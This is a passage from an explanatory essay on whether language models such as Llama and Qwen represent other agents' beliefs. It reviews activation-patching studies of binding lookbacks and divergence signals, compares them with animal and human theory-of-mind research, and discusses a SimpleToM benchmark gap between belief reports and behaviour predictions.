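Prakash and colleagues propose that Llama uses these IDs in a pattern they call a *lookback*. The model copies a reference to two places. One copy, the *address*, sits beside some stored content, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later token where the model may need that content. An attention head at the later token then computes

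*attention weight ∝ exp((W_Q · r_later) · (W_K · r_earlier) / √d)*

Here *r_later* and *r_earlier* are the residual vectors at the two tokens, *W_Q* and *W_K* are the head's query and key matrices, and *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The pointer and the address can differ, as long as the two matrices map them to closely matching vectors. The head then attends to the earlier token and copies the payload to the later one.

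A cloakroom ticket works in much the same way. The attendant tears it in two, pins one half to the coat and gives the other half to the owner. The number on the ticket doesn't describe the coat, but it is enough to find the coat.

For stories that don't mention who can see whom, the hypothesised algorithm is:

1. Give each character, container and drink an ordering ID.
2. At each drink's token, store an address made of the character's and container's IDs, with the drink's own ID as the payload. At "coffee", the address is (character 2, container 2) and the payload is "drink 2".
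3. When the question names Carla and the cup, bring their IDs to the final token as a pointer.
4. Match the pointer to the address at "coffee" and fetch "drink 2". This is the *binding lookback*.
5. Use "drink 2" as a new pointer, match it to the ID at "coffee", and fetch the word itself. This is the *answer lookback*.

The published pseudocode sets an answer only when the pointer matches an address. A question about Bob and the cup produces the pointer (character 1, container 2), which matches no address. The right answer is "unknown", but the algorithm has no step that produces it.

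### One swap, two predicted answers

The answer lookback gives the clearest test. In the base story, the question is about Carla and the cup, and the answer is "coffee". The source story mentions Carla and her cup before Bob and his bottle, and it has new drinks, with tea in Carla's cup. The pointer should therefore be "drink 2" in the base run and "drink 1" in the source run. The researchers copied the residual vector at the final token, the colon after "Answer", from the source run into the base run.

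If the vector already holds the word at the time of this swap, the algorithm predicts that the answer will become "tea". If the vector still holds the pointer, the model should look up drink 1 in the *base* story and answer "beer". Llama-3-70B answered "beer" when the researchers swapped the vector at any layer from 34 to 52, and "tea" in all 80 cases when they swapped it after layer 56. The model therefore seems to use the pointer to fetch the word between layers 52 and 56.

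Like "box" in the Sally example, "beer" is the right answer to neither run and cannot have come from the source story. The result also shows that the pointer does not pick out Carla by name, since such a pointer would have led to her drink in the base story, "coffee".

A simpler explanation is still possible. The base story has only two drinks, so a patch that just stopped the model from saying "coffee" might lead it to say "beer" by default. Sahin and colleagues mention a similar problem with their two-location stories, where a pointer is hard to distinguish from a bias in where the heads attend. Stories with three characters, containers and drinks make a better test, and Prakash and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-14B uses the same two lookbacks on them.

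The other swaps test the earlier steps:

| What the researchers replaced in the base run | Predicted answer | Layers where Llama-3-70B gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Character and container tokens, with the drink tokens held fixed | beer | 20–34 |
| Drink tokens, so that each drink gets the other's IDs | beer | 33–38 |
| Final token, holding the pointer | beer | 34–52 |
| Final token, holding the word | tea | after 56 |

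The swap at the character and container tokens works only if the drink tokens stay fixed. Otherwise, the new IDs reach both the pointer and the address, which still match, so the algorithm predicts that the answer will stay the same. When the researchers ran this version, the answer did not reliably switch to the other drink. In the cloakroom, changing the number before the attendant tears the ticket doesn't affect which coat the owner gets back, but changing only the owner's half does.

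Whole-vector swaps are fat-handed, so Prakash and colleagues also looked for a smaller set of directions with the same effect. They collected activations from 500 samples, computed the main directions along which these varied, trained a mask to select as few of them as possible, and swapped only those. This method resembles distributed alignment search, except that it selects from a fixed set of directions instead of learning new ones. In Llama-3-70B, swapping the selected directions at the final token also produced "beer" and "tea" at the predicted depths.

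The results on these stories strongly meet the dependence condition. The researchers predicted which drink the model would name, which is a stricter test than making the model more accurate or pushing it towards a preferred answer. Their prediction for interventions at the final token changed with layer depth, as the algorithm required. But the state at that token between layers 34 and 52 seems to mean something like "the drink mentioned first", which is not obviously about anyone's belief.

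### When Bob can see Carla

For stories that specify who can see whom, Prakash and colleagues propose a further step, the *visibility lookback*. The model creates a *visibility ID* at the sentence stating that Bob can observe Carla. One copy of the ID stays there as an address, and another goes to the later tokens as a pointer. When the two copies match, the model fetches information about Carla, which lets it answer questions about Bob as though he knew what Carla had done.

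The test pairs a base story in which the character in the question cannot see the other character, so the answer is "unknown", with a source story in which he can. The patch should change the answer from "unknown" to the drink he would have seen.

| Tokens patched | Layers where "unknown" changed to the drink |
|---|---|
| Visibility sentence only | 10–23 |
| Question and answer only | after 31 |
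| Both | after 10 |

Neither patch works on its own between layers 24 and 31. The researchers' explanation is that the model has made both copies of the visibility ID by then but has not yet used them. Patching the visibility sentence changes only the address, and patching the question changes only the pointer, so after either patch the two don't match and the model retrieves nothing. Patching both places makes them match again. After layer 31, the payload has already reached the question, so patching the question is enough.

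This evidence is weaker than the "beer" result. If several layers each copied part of the information across, each single patch would move only some of it, so both could fail. The double patch's success is also less surprising, because that patch replaces much of what differs between the two runs.

These experiments also don't show what the payload represents. The researchers blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences, and found that the second visibility sentence needed information from the earlier ones even in layers where the characters' IDs should already have formed. They speculate that the payload is the ordering ID of the character being watched. With only two characters, though, a payload meaning "Carla" would have the same effect as one meaning "the other character" or "nothing is hidden from Bob". A third character would distinguish these possibilities,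 but when the researchers added one, none of the three models could reliably answer the questions that depended on who could see whom, so there was no successful behaviour to analyse.

### Filling a cup and having a belief about it

In the stories without visibility sentences, the model binds Bob to the bottle and the beer because Bob filled the bottle with beer. This binding is also enough to answer the question "What did Bob pour into the bottle?" The algorithm's inputs are the characters, containers and drinks, plus the character and container named in the question, so it would run the same way if the question did not contain the word "believe".

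No character in CausalToM is ever wrong. Bob either knows what is in a container or has no idea, so the model never has to attribute a belief that conflicts with the story's facts, as it must to predict that Sally will look in the basket. Still, the model can't just report what each container holds, because it must answer "unknown" rather than "coffee" when the question is about Bob and the cup. In one experiment, Prakash and colleagues swapped the characters' ordering IDs while holding the containers' IDs and the drink tokens fixed, and "unknown" changed to a drink. The answer therefore depends on which character the question is about, but this would also be true of a model that only tracked who had filled which container.

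Steele, Wen and Han (2026) make a related objection in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. In the lookback account, the believer is one part of an address, and nothing in the address marks the stored information as something a character believes. They think a separate signal marks it as a belief and works together with the lookback.

The visibility step comes closer to attributing a belief. Carla fills the cup with coffee whether or not Bob can see her, so a record of who filled what is the same in both versions. Only Bob's view of the event differs, and the model changes its answer about him accordingly. The Sally-Anne test also relies on this link between what people see and what they believe. But the prompt includes the link in its rules, and the story specifies who can observe whom, so a model could follow those instructions without any broader grasp of belief.

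Steele and colleagues tested the link in short stories with no such list of rules. Anna paints a cup one colour, Ben paints it another, and Carol sees only one of them do it. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B's answer about what colour she believed the cup was also changed in 99% of cases. Adding a sentence about visibility made no difference when the story stated what someone believed. They conclude that a stated belief needs no visibility lookback, and that the model stores stated beliefs and beliefs based on seeing in largely the same way. Carol's belief can also be false in these stories, if she misses the second coat. However, this experiment changed the text, not the activations, so it does not locate the step that turns seeing into believing.

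### Other models and longer stories

Prakash and colleagues repeated the interventions on Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, with 80 samples per experiment, and report the same mechanism in both. Because they had limited compute, they swapped only whole vectors in these models, so the evidence that a small set of directions is enough comes from Llama-3-70B alone.

The researchers also tested Llama-3-70B on BigToM, which includes false beliefs. In one pair, the base story was the one about Noor's milk, with "almond milk" as the right answer, and the source story was an unrelated one with the answer "thrilling plot". Patching the final token's activation from the source story into the base story between layers 33 and 51 made the model answer "oat milk", the other possibility in Noor's story. After layer 59, the same patch produced "thrilling plot". The visibility experiments also followed the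 earlier pattern, with a gap between layers 17 and 26 where neither patch worked alone.

This is good evidence that the lookback is not specific to bottles and cups, although the researchers call it preliminary because they could not repeat every experiment. The directions holding the pointer in BigToM also differed considerably from those in CausalToM. The model seems to use the same procedure in both datasets but to encode the information differently, which falls short of Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion.

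Longer texts raise a different problem. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, point out that the evidence for ordering IDs in the lookback work comes from texts with two or three groups of things to bind, and from questions about the last item in each group. They studied nine models with up to 72 billion parameters, using lists such as one in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. The base question was about Tim. In the source run, Ann came second in the list and loved pie, and the question was about her. Copying the final token's vector across should then give a different answer for each kind of pointer:

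| What the pointer picks out | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The second person in the list | jam |
| Ann | ale |
| The word "pie" | pie |

In lists of 20, order alone controlled the answer near the beginning and end, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where models relied more on the other two kinds of pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a formula combining all three, and its predictions for Gemma-2-2B had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only order scored 0.44, worse than treating every item as equally likely. This is compatible with the result for Bob and Carla, where the "beer" swap favours order over names, but it makes it unlikely that ordering IDs alone would keep track of who believes what in a novel.

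In the restaurant stories, a container's contents also never change after someone fills it, whereas Anne moves Sally's marble. Oh and Demberg (2026) studied such changes in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, though without characters or beliefs. Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, someone swaps the contents, and the model has to output what is in Box R. They found that four Gemma and Llama models compute the effect of the swap when the question arrives, rather than updating their record of the boxes when they process the swap. The models then retrieve "sock" from where the text first mentions it.

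They also found attention heads that behave like the pointer in a lookback. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, they copied these heads' attention pattern from a run where the right answer was the first object in its list. This raised the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original list, by 6.79. As a separate control, they copied the pattern from a run with different objects but the same boxes and swap, so it should have pointed to the same place as the original pattern. This raised the logit of "egg", an object from that other run, by only 0.26, which suggests that the pattern carries a location and not the object itself. If models handle beliefs in the same way, there may be no state representing Sally's current belief until someone asks about her.

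All the swaps in CausalToM start from questions that the model answered correctly, so they don't show what happens when it fails. You et al. studied failures on nested beliefs in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. When these models answered correctly, hiding the paragraph that determines the full chain of beliefs made the right answer at least 160,000 times less likely. Many of their wrong answers would have been correct for a question with fewer layers of belief. In 81% of those cases for one model and 90% for the other, the most influential paragraph was the one that determines the answer to the simpler question, so the models were still retrieving information from the story, but from the wrong perspective.

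## Whether the state that causes the answer is about beliefs

In the restaurant stories, a record of who filled which container would produce many of the same answers as a record of who believes what. This is a problem for the content condition, which requires the answer to depend on the belief itself. Psychologists have debated the same problem in chimpanzees for decades, and their debate helps show what could settle it for a language model.

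### Reading minds or reading behaviour

In an experiment published in 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues released a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee into a shared enclosure from opposite sides. Some food lay in the open, and some behind a barrier that hid it from the dominant animal. The subordinates tended to go for the hidden food, and the researchers concluded that chimpanzees know what others can see.

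Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli disagreed. They argued in 2007 that a chimpanzee could manage this with rules about behaviour, such as leaving food alone if there is a clear line from the dominant animal's eyes to it. Nobody can observe another animal's seeing, so even a chimpanzee that reads minds has to start from posture, gaze and barriers. Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, sets out the two hypotheses as causal chains, following the philosopher Elliott Sober:

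- *Mindreading*: dominant's behaviour → subordinate's beliefs about that behaviour → subordinate's beliefs about the dominant's mind → subordinate's behaviour
- *Behaviour-reading*: dominant's behaviour → subordinate's beliefs about that behaviour → subordinate's behaviour

Both chains start from the same evidence and end in the same action. Researchers call this the *logical problem*.

Each side says that its own hypothesis is simpler. Behaviour-reading leaves out the step of representing mental states, but it may need many separate rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024), Fletcher and Carruthers counted at least nine in Penn and Povinelli's account of the chimpanzee experiments. Andrew Whiten's *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* (1996) distinguishes the two by treating a mental state as an *intervening variable*.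 In the summary that Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner give in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (2016), an animal represents a mental state when it groups various causes and effects under a common internal code. Suppose a chimpanzee has four cues to whether a rival can see some food, and three ways to respond. Linking every cue to every response takes twelve rules, whereas linking the cues to one variable and that variable to the responses takes seven.

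The fact that a model with the variable needs five fewer rules does not show that the chimpanzee has the variable. As Hayley Clatterbuck points out in a chapter on causal models of mindreading, formal criteria for trading off fit against complexity explain why such a model is attractive, but they don't provide a way to test for the variable. Sober proposed a procedure in *Black box inference* (1998), and Andrews discusses a later version that combines two tasks. A chimpanzee can steal food through a transparent or an opaque tunnel in one task, and use a noisy or a silent trapdoor in the other. If a single variable such as "my rival will notice" controls both choices, a chimpanzee that picks the opaque tunnel should be more likely to pick the silent trapdoor, even after we take into account what it can see and hear. If it has two unrelated rules, one choice should not help us predict the other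 once we have taken those cues into account.

Andrews doubts that Sober's test separates the hypotheses. A behaviour-reader could also group the transparent tunnel and the noisy trapdoor together as ways of getting detected, in the minimal sense in which litmus paper detects acid. The two choices would then go together without any thought about minds. The test can therefore reveal a shared variable but not what it represents. Some sceptics demand evidence that the variable is specifically mental. Others accept any variable that unifies the behaviours, and Penn and Povinelli came close to this when they allowed that grouping very different behaviours by their common mental cause would count.

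Bugnyar and colleagues tested ravens, which hide food and guard it from other birds. Each raven first learned to look through a peephole into the next room. It then received food to hide while a loudspeaker in that room played the sounds of another raven. Nine ravens hid their food faster and returned to improve the hiding places less often when the peephole was open than when the peepholes and windows were closed. No other bird was in sight, so the ravens had no gaze to follow. The researchers conclude that ravens meet Whiten's criterion. However, the birds did not reliably choose hiding places outside the peephole's view, and "detected" would describe the ravens' variable about as well as "seen".

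Researchers who study animals have to infer an intervening variable from patterns in behaviour, while those who study language models can look for the variable inside the model and change it. They can also run a more direct version of Sober's test by taking the signal that affects answers in one task and adding it to the model's activations in another. If the second task's answers shift as predicted, the two tasks share a variable. This doesn't establish what the variable is about, and Andrews's worry applies here too.

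### Out-of-date beliefs, photographs and lists

Sahin and colleagues ran this kind of test with three tasks. In each task, something records a fact, the fact changes, and the record then contains either the old version or the new one.

| Task | Record keeps the old version | Record has the new version | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice sees Bob move it | Where would Alice go to find the truck? |
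| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture before Bob moves the truck | The photographer takes it afterwards | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
| Python code | `b = a.copy()`, then an item in `a` changes | `b = a`, then an item in `a` changes | What is that item in `b`? |

In Python, `a.copy()` creates a separate list, which keeps its old contents when `a` changes. Writing `b = a` gives the same list a second name, or *alias*, so any change to `a` also shows up in `b`. Sahin and colleagues call a record *diverged* when it no longer matches the current state. They used three stories for beliefs and photographs (about a food truck, dyed hair and a library book) and one template for code.

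They then patched the attention heads of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct one at a time, at the final token. In the most informative comparison, the two stories differ in divergence but have the same answer. For example, in the source story Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, and in the base story she sees it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, so the answer to both is "Elm Avenue". If a head carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date, copying its output from the source story into the base story should push the model towards "Juniper Lane", where the truck was before it moved. Neither run gives that answer by itself, as with "box" in the Sally example. A second comparison changes only the answer, and a third changes both the answer and divergence.

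Each head's score is how much patching it raises the logit of the predicted answer relative to the logit of the originally correct one. If the predicted answer, "Juniper Lane", trails by 6 logits without the patch and by 4 with it, the head scores 2.

Heads that responded to divergence were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and heads that responded to the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. Across all 1,920 heads, the divergence and answer scores had a correlation of only 0.21. When both divergence and the answer changed, each head's score was close to the sum of its divergence and answer scores. The sum had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual score, compared with 0.81 for the divergence score alone and 0.72 for the answer score alone. In Gemma-2-27B-it, a model from a different family, the two groups of heads came in the same order, and the correlation for the sum was 0.99. These results fit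 a two-step process in which the model first detects whether the record has diverged and then retrieves the place.

The heads that mattered for divergence were also much the same in all three tasks. In Qwen, the raw scores had a correlation of 0.87 between belief and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between belief and photographs. Since the last correlation is lower, some heads could matter more for beliefs than for photographs. Patching had a statistically significant effect for 49 heads in the belief stories and 19 in the photograph stories, so at least 30 heads passed the threshold in the belief stories but not in the photograph stories. But the photograph threshold was higher, and in Gemma more heads had a significant effect in the photograph stories (47) than in the belief stories (38).

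### Moving the signal from one task to another

Two tasks could use the same heads to carry different signals. To test for this, Sahin and colleagues picked 22 heads that mattered for divergence in the belief stories. For each task, they measured how each head's average output differed between diverged and up-to-date records. They then added these differences to the heads' outputs in the belief stories and compared the effect with that of adding random vectors of the same length.

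Directions from the belief task moved the model's answers about beliefs 20.9 logits towards the other location. Directions from photographs moved them 23.2 logits, and directions from code moved them 15.6. Reversing a direction reversed its effect, and shuffling the directions among the heads reduced the effect to less than 1 logit. The photograph directions had a larger effect than the belief directions even though the test favoured the belief directions, which the researchers had calculated from the same prompts.

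The signal transferred less well to the other two tasks. The table gives each effect as a percentage of what the task's own directions achieved:

| Directions taken from | Answers about beliefs | Answers about photographs | Answers about code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

The results suggest that the three tasks use overlapping but not identical signals, since an identical signal should put every figure near 100%. Transfer may be uneven partly because the researchers chose the heads for their effect on beliefs. They also rescaled every direction to the normal length for the task they were steering, so the experiment shows that the directions are similar but not that the signals are equally strong.

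A shift of 20.9 logits multiplies the odds of the other answer by about a billion, but even that may not change the model's answer. In a separate experiment, described earlier, Sahin and colleagues steered the residual stream before layer 42 and changed where the retrieval heads attended. In false-belief stories, this moved the logit difference by 13.5 on average, but accuracy only fell from 97% to 94%. Steering in a random direction had almost the same effect on accuracy. Steering worked better in true-belief stories, where accuracy fell from 93% to 64%, and only to 86% with a random direction. This required adding four times the average difference between the two kinds of story. The evidence for the dependence condition is therefore good for the logit difference between places, but weaker for the model's answers.

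The changed attention also explains only part of the effect. When the researchers steered the model but restored the retrieval heads' original queries, they undid 21% of the shift in false-belief stories and 58% in true-belief stories, so the signal must also reach the answer by other routes.

### Out of date, or mentioned first?

In the belief and photograph stories, an out-of-date record always names the first place mentioned, and an up-to-date one always names the second. A head that tracked only the order of mention would therefore be almost impossible to tell apart from one that tracked divergence between the record and reality, which could undermine the conclusions drawn from these stories.

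Sahin and colleagues used code to separate divergence from the item's position, because they could move the relevant item without changing whether `b` was a copy. They ran 144 short programs and measured how similar the heads' outputs were for each pair of programs. If the heads track divergence, two programs with copies should produce similar outputs wherever the item is. The similarities had a correlation of 0.85 with the copy/alias distinction, and at most 0.21 with any of three measures of the item's position.

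In a second set of programs, where `a` had both a copy and an alias, position correlated with the heads' outputs more strongly than divergence did. The researchers therefore repeated the patching with pairs of programs matched so that the answer was at the same position in both. Patching the divergence heads still pushed the model towards the predicted answer, about as strongly as in unmatched pairs. The effect therefore doesn't require a difference in position, at least in code, but nobody ran this control on the stories about Alice.

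The second set of programs also gives a clue to the signal's content. Some questions were about an item that had not changed, so the copy and the original agreed on it. The heads' outputs still distinguished the copy from the alias, and after controlling for that distinction, the researchers detected no effect of whether the particular item had changed. Alice's equivalent would be a signal that she has missed *something*, even if she is right about the truck. So "this record is separate from the current one" may describe the signal better than "this record is wrong".

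### No belief, or a belief built from general parts

Someone could conclude that Qwen attributes no belief to Alice, because the signal that changes its answer means something like "use the stored version, not the current one" and works much the same way for a photograph or a Python list. On this view, the signal is no more about Alice's belief than about the Python variable `b`. Like Andrews's "detected", it would be a real intervening variable with the wrong content for attributing a belief.

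A difference between the three tasks supports this reading. Alice is mistaken about where the truck is now, but the old photograph and the copied list aren't mistaken. The photograph, for example, correctly shows where the truck was when the photo was taken. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, a brain-imaging paper, explains a false belief as a difference in perspective, in which the believer and the reader both represent an object's current location but represent it differently. A signal common to all three tasks can't represent Alice as having a different perspective in this sense.

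Alternatively, the model may build belief attributions out of general parts. To represent Alice as believing that the truck is on Elm Avenue, a system needs something for Alice, something for Elm Avenue, and a divergence signal, which marks the place as where she thinks the truck is rather than where it is. It can use each of these for other purposes. The belief-attributing state would then be the divergence signal together with the agent it is bound to, and this combination has to meet the content condition.

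The argument against belief attribution is convincing for the signal alone, but it doesn't rule out a belief-attributing state made of several parts. The content condition is about what a state represents, and it doesn't require machinery used only for that purpose. A calculator uses the same circuits to add prices and distances, but the total is still a price when the inputs are prices.

But this defence needs evidence that the model ties the signal to a particular agent, and the food-truck stories can't provide it. Each story has a question about one character and two possible places, so the model could answer using a signal that doesn't identify whose record it concerns. The lookback experiments found a pointer that depends on the character in the question, but mostly in stories where no character has a false belief.

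Sahin and colleagues favour the view that the model uses general-purpose state tracking. They think the overlap with Python makes it unlikely that the model relies on memorised false-belief stories, though an abstract template could still explain the results. They caution that finding no preference for beliefs in these heads doesn't rule out a belief-specific circuit elsewhere, and they leave open whether the model reasons about minds at all. Their experiments cover two instruction-tuned models and simple stories with no nested beliefs or characters who change their minds more than once.

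The state could also be something between the two readings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill think that some animals track *registrations*. A registration links an agent to an object and the place where the agent last encountered it. Tracking registrations is enough to pass some false-belief tests, but a registration leaves out how the agent thinks of the object. If Alice doesn't know that the taco truck is also Bob's home, she can think the truck is on Elm Avenue without thinking that Bob's home is there. A divergence signal bound to Alice, the truck and a place would amount to a registration, and questions about Bob's home would show whether the model represents anything more.

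### Whether people meet the same standard

Deborah Zaitchik devised the photograph task for children in 1990, and brain researchers adopted it as a control. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, a meta-analysis, gives a typical pair of stories. In one, Julia sees an ice cream van go to the lake but doesn't see it turn off to the town hall. In the other, she photographs the van in front of a pond, and it then moves to the market place. The question in both cases is about an outdated location, so greater brain activity during the first story should reflect something about beliefs.

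*Taking common ground into account* reports a typical result. False-belief stories produced more activity than false-photograph stories in the precuneus, the medial prefrontal cortex, and the *temporoparietal junction* (TPJ), a region above and behind the ear, on both sides of the brain. In Qwen, by contrast, the photograph signal worked on beliefs at least as well as the belief signal did. The photograph control still has the weakness described above, that old photographs aren't mistaken, and researchers disagree about what it isolates. Callejas and colleagues asked in 2011 whether it tests theory of mind or working memory.

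Recordings from single neurons allow a closer comparison. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021), in *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, recorded from 212 neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex of 11 people. According to Massachusetts General Hospital (2021), the participants were having brain surgery for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. They listened to short stories, such as one in which Tom leaves and someone moves a jar from a table to a cupboard, and answered questions about what Tom thought or what a picture showed.

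Decoders using the combined activity of 49 neurons distinguished false beliefs from true ones with 78% accuracy. The same decoders performed at chance (50%) on physical records that were either out of date or still accurate. In some stories, Tom left but watched the move through a window. The neurons' activity still predicted whether his belief was true, so they weren't just responding to his leaving. The decoders were also at chance when people judged their own imagined beliefs.

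Both studies selected units for their response to beliefs and then tested them on records that weren't beliefs. The signal carried over to these records in Qwen but not in the neurons, so the human evidence is stronger on the content condition. The comparison isn't quite even, because Sahin and colleagues tested every attention head, while Jamali and colleagues sampled one small area of the brain. A general signal for out-of-date records could exist elsewhere in the brain and feed into these neurons.

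The human evidence is weaker on the dependence condition, because Jamali and colleagues recorded neurons without altering them. Decoding accuracy fell from 72% when people answered correctly to 56% when they answered wrongly. We would expect this drop if the neurons help produce the answer, but also if a misheard story disrupted both the neurons and the answer. However, the researchers found no general change in activity of the kind that a lapse in attention might cause.

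*Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation* (2010), by Liane Young and colleagues, provides causal evidence. In two experiments, they used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the right TPJ, which led people to rely less on an actor's mental states when making moral judgments. Someone affected this way might, for instance, judge a failed poisoner more leniently because nobody got hurt. In *Increasing the role of belief information in moral judgments* (2015), Massaro, Durieux and colleagues applied a weak electric current to the same region and reported the opposite effect.

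These experiments show that the region affects how people use information about beliefs. They don't show which state in the region is responsible, because magnetic pulses affect a vast number of neurons at once. They also didn't replace one attributed belief with another, for example by making someone who thinks Sally believes the object is in the basket think she believes it is in the box. The dependence condition, as defined here, requires that kind of replacement, and patching a language model comes far closer to it than stimulating a brain does.

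It isn't unfair to ask for more evidence about a model than we usually ask for about people. The causal-role requirement concerns what happens inside a system, so people may well meet it even if researchers haven't shown that they do. A model's right answers are also weaker evidence than a child's, because the model has processed a huge number of texts about false beliefs.

A double standard about the requirement itself would be harder to defend. Cameron Buckner, one of the raven researchers, uses the word *anthropofabulation* for judging animals by an idealised picture of human ability that people would fail to match. Requiring a model to use parts that handle only beliefs could be an example. Even if people have a brain region devoted to beliefs, they also need memory, attention and language to follow the Sally story, and nobody concludes from this that they attribute no belief to her.

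### An experiment with three agents

Sahin and colleagues suggest testing stories with three or more places, or asking about different characters' versions of events. An experiment that does both could separate the two readings. Let both stories introduce Alice, Ben and Cara in that order and then move a key through four places:

- *Base story*: the key goes from a drawer to a shelf, a box and a tray. Alice leaves while it is in the drawer, Ben while it is on the shelf, and Cara while it is in the box. The question is where Alice thinks it is.
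- *Source story*: the key goes from a cup to a jar, a bag and a tin. Alice leaves while it is in the cup, Cara while it is in the jar, and Ben while it is in the bag. The question is where Ben thinks it is.

The researcher then copies activations at the final token from the source run into the base run. The new answer should depend on what they carry:

| What the copied activations carry | Predicted answer |
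|---|---|
| "This record is out of date" | drawer |
| "The third place in the story" | box |
| Ben | shelf |
| The answer word | bag |

The answer "shelf" would support the view that the model tracks whose belief it is looking up, since that is where Ben thinks the key is in the base story. "Drawer" would fit a general signal that a character is out of date, since both Alice and Ben are. But the answer would also stay "drawer" if the patch had missed the relevant activations. To rule that out, the researcher could add a fourth character who sees every move, and check that copying the same activations from a question about this character changes the answer to "tray".

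Research on humans has a similar gap. In *The neural representation of mental beliefs held by two agents*, Özdem, Brass and colleagues (2019) wrote that most studies had looked at how people understand a single mind, and they set out to study beliefs held by two agents.

Even "shelf" would not fully establish the content condition, because the model might treat the three characters like three labelled cameras. The next test would give Ben a real camera. In the base story, he photographs the key on the shelf, watches someone move it to the box, and leaves before it goes to the tray. The question is what his photograph shows, and the answer is "shelf". In the source story, which uses other places, his camera takes its picture on a timer after he has left but before the last move, and the question is where he thinks the key is. If copying activations from the source run changes the base answer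 to "box", the model must distinguish what Ben believes from what his photograph shows. Neither his name nor the general signal could produce that change, because both records are Ben's and both are out of date. The order of the records couldn't either, because the belief comes first in the source story and second in the base story.

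## Whether the same state must drive reports, predictions and reasoning

The breadth condition requires the same state to drive several kinds of output, but the patching experiments mostly used one kind of question each. Prakash and colleagues asked what Bob believes a bottle contains, while Sahin and colleagues asked where Alice would go to find the truck. A state that controls one of these answers might have no effect on the other.

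The main argument for it is that a belief does not lead to any particular action on its own. If Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, she will open the basket if she wants the marble, and leave it shut if she wants an empty container for her hat. On Fodor's account and others like it, a reader predicts what she will do by combining the belief attributed to her with an attributed desire. Suppose a researcher changes a model's state so that it represents Sally as thinking the marble is in the box. Four answers should then change:

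| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Sally think the marble is? | basket | box |
| She wants the marble. Which container will she open? | basket | box |
| She wants an empty container for her hat. Which will she open? | box | basket |
| She opens the box and sees the marble. Is she surprised? | yes | no |

If a state only made the word "box" more likely, the model would get the hat question wrong. A state that changed only the model's answer about what Sally thinks would label her belief without affecting the model's other predictions about her.

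Requiring the same state to drive reports, predictions and reasoning may also be too strong. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) cites work by Ian Apperly on people with certain clinical profiles, who correctly identify others' beliefs but fail to use them in social predictions. It would be strange to conclude that these people attribute no beliefs. Predicting an action also requires knowing other things, such as what Sally wants, and a model may get those wrong. A reasonable compromise is to require that the state *can* affect several kinds of answer when the model has the other knowledge it needs. A state that affected only belief reports would still fail this requirement, while one that affected more kinds of answer would meet it to a greater degree.

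### Mary and the mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) showed that reports and predictions can differ widely. In one of its two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story has three questions, in this case whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying would be reasonable. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged valid.

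They tested 21 models. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o's 15.3% on judgement is too low to be guesswork. It usually called the purchase unreasonable, as though Mary had known about the mould.

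A weakness of the design, however, is that the main character never knows the key fact, so the right answer to the awareness question is always "no", and the action in the judgement question is always reasonable. A model biased towards answering "no" would do well on awareness and badly on judgement without tracking what the character knows. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 91.8% on awareness, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%, so a high score on that question may not mean much. This bias can't explain the poor results on behaviour, where both options describe an action.

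Gu and colleagues then included the awareness question and the model's own answer in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. GPT-4o improved to 83% on behaviour but only 42% on judgement. Telling the models to think step by step helped less. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying her toolbox, which has a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o considered what the neighbour would do if they knew or suspected a snake was inside, and wrongly predicted that they would call animal control.

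The reminder shows that these models can often predict Mary's behaviour from a written statement about her awareness, but not why they fail without it. The model may have represented Mary as unaware and failed to use that state, or it may never have formed the state because nobody had asked about her awareness. Only the first would be evidence that the state isn't broadly used. To distinguish the two, researchers could probe for a representation of Mary's awareness while the model answers the behaviour question, then patch in activations from a run with the reminder.

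### Where newer models stand

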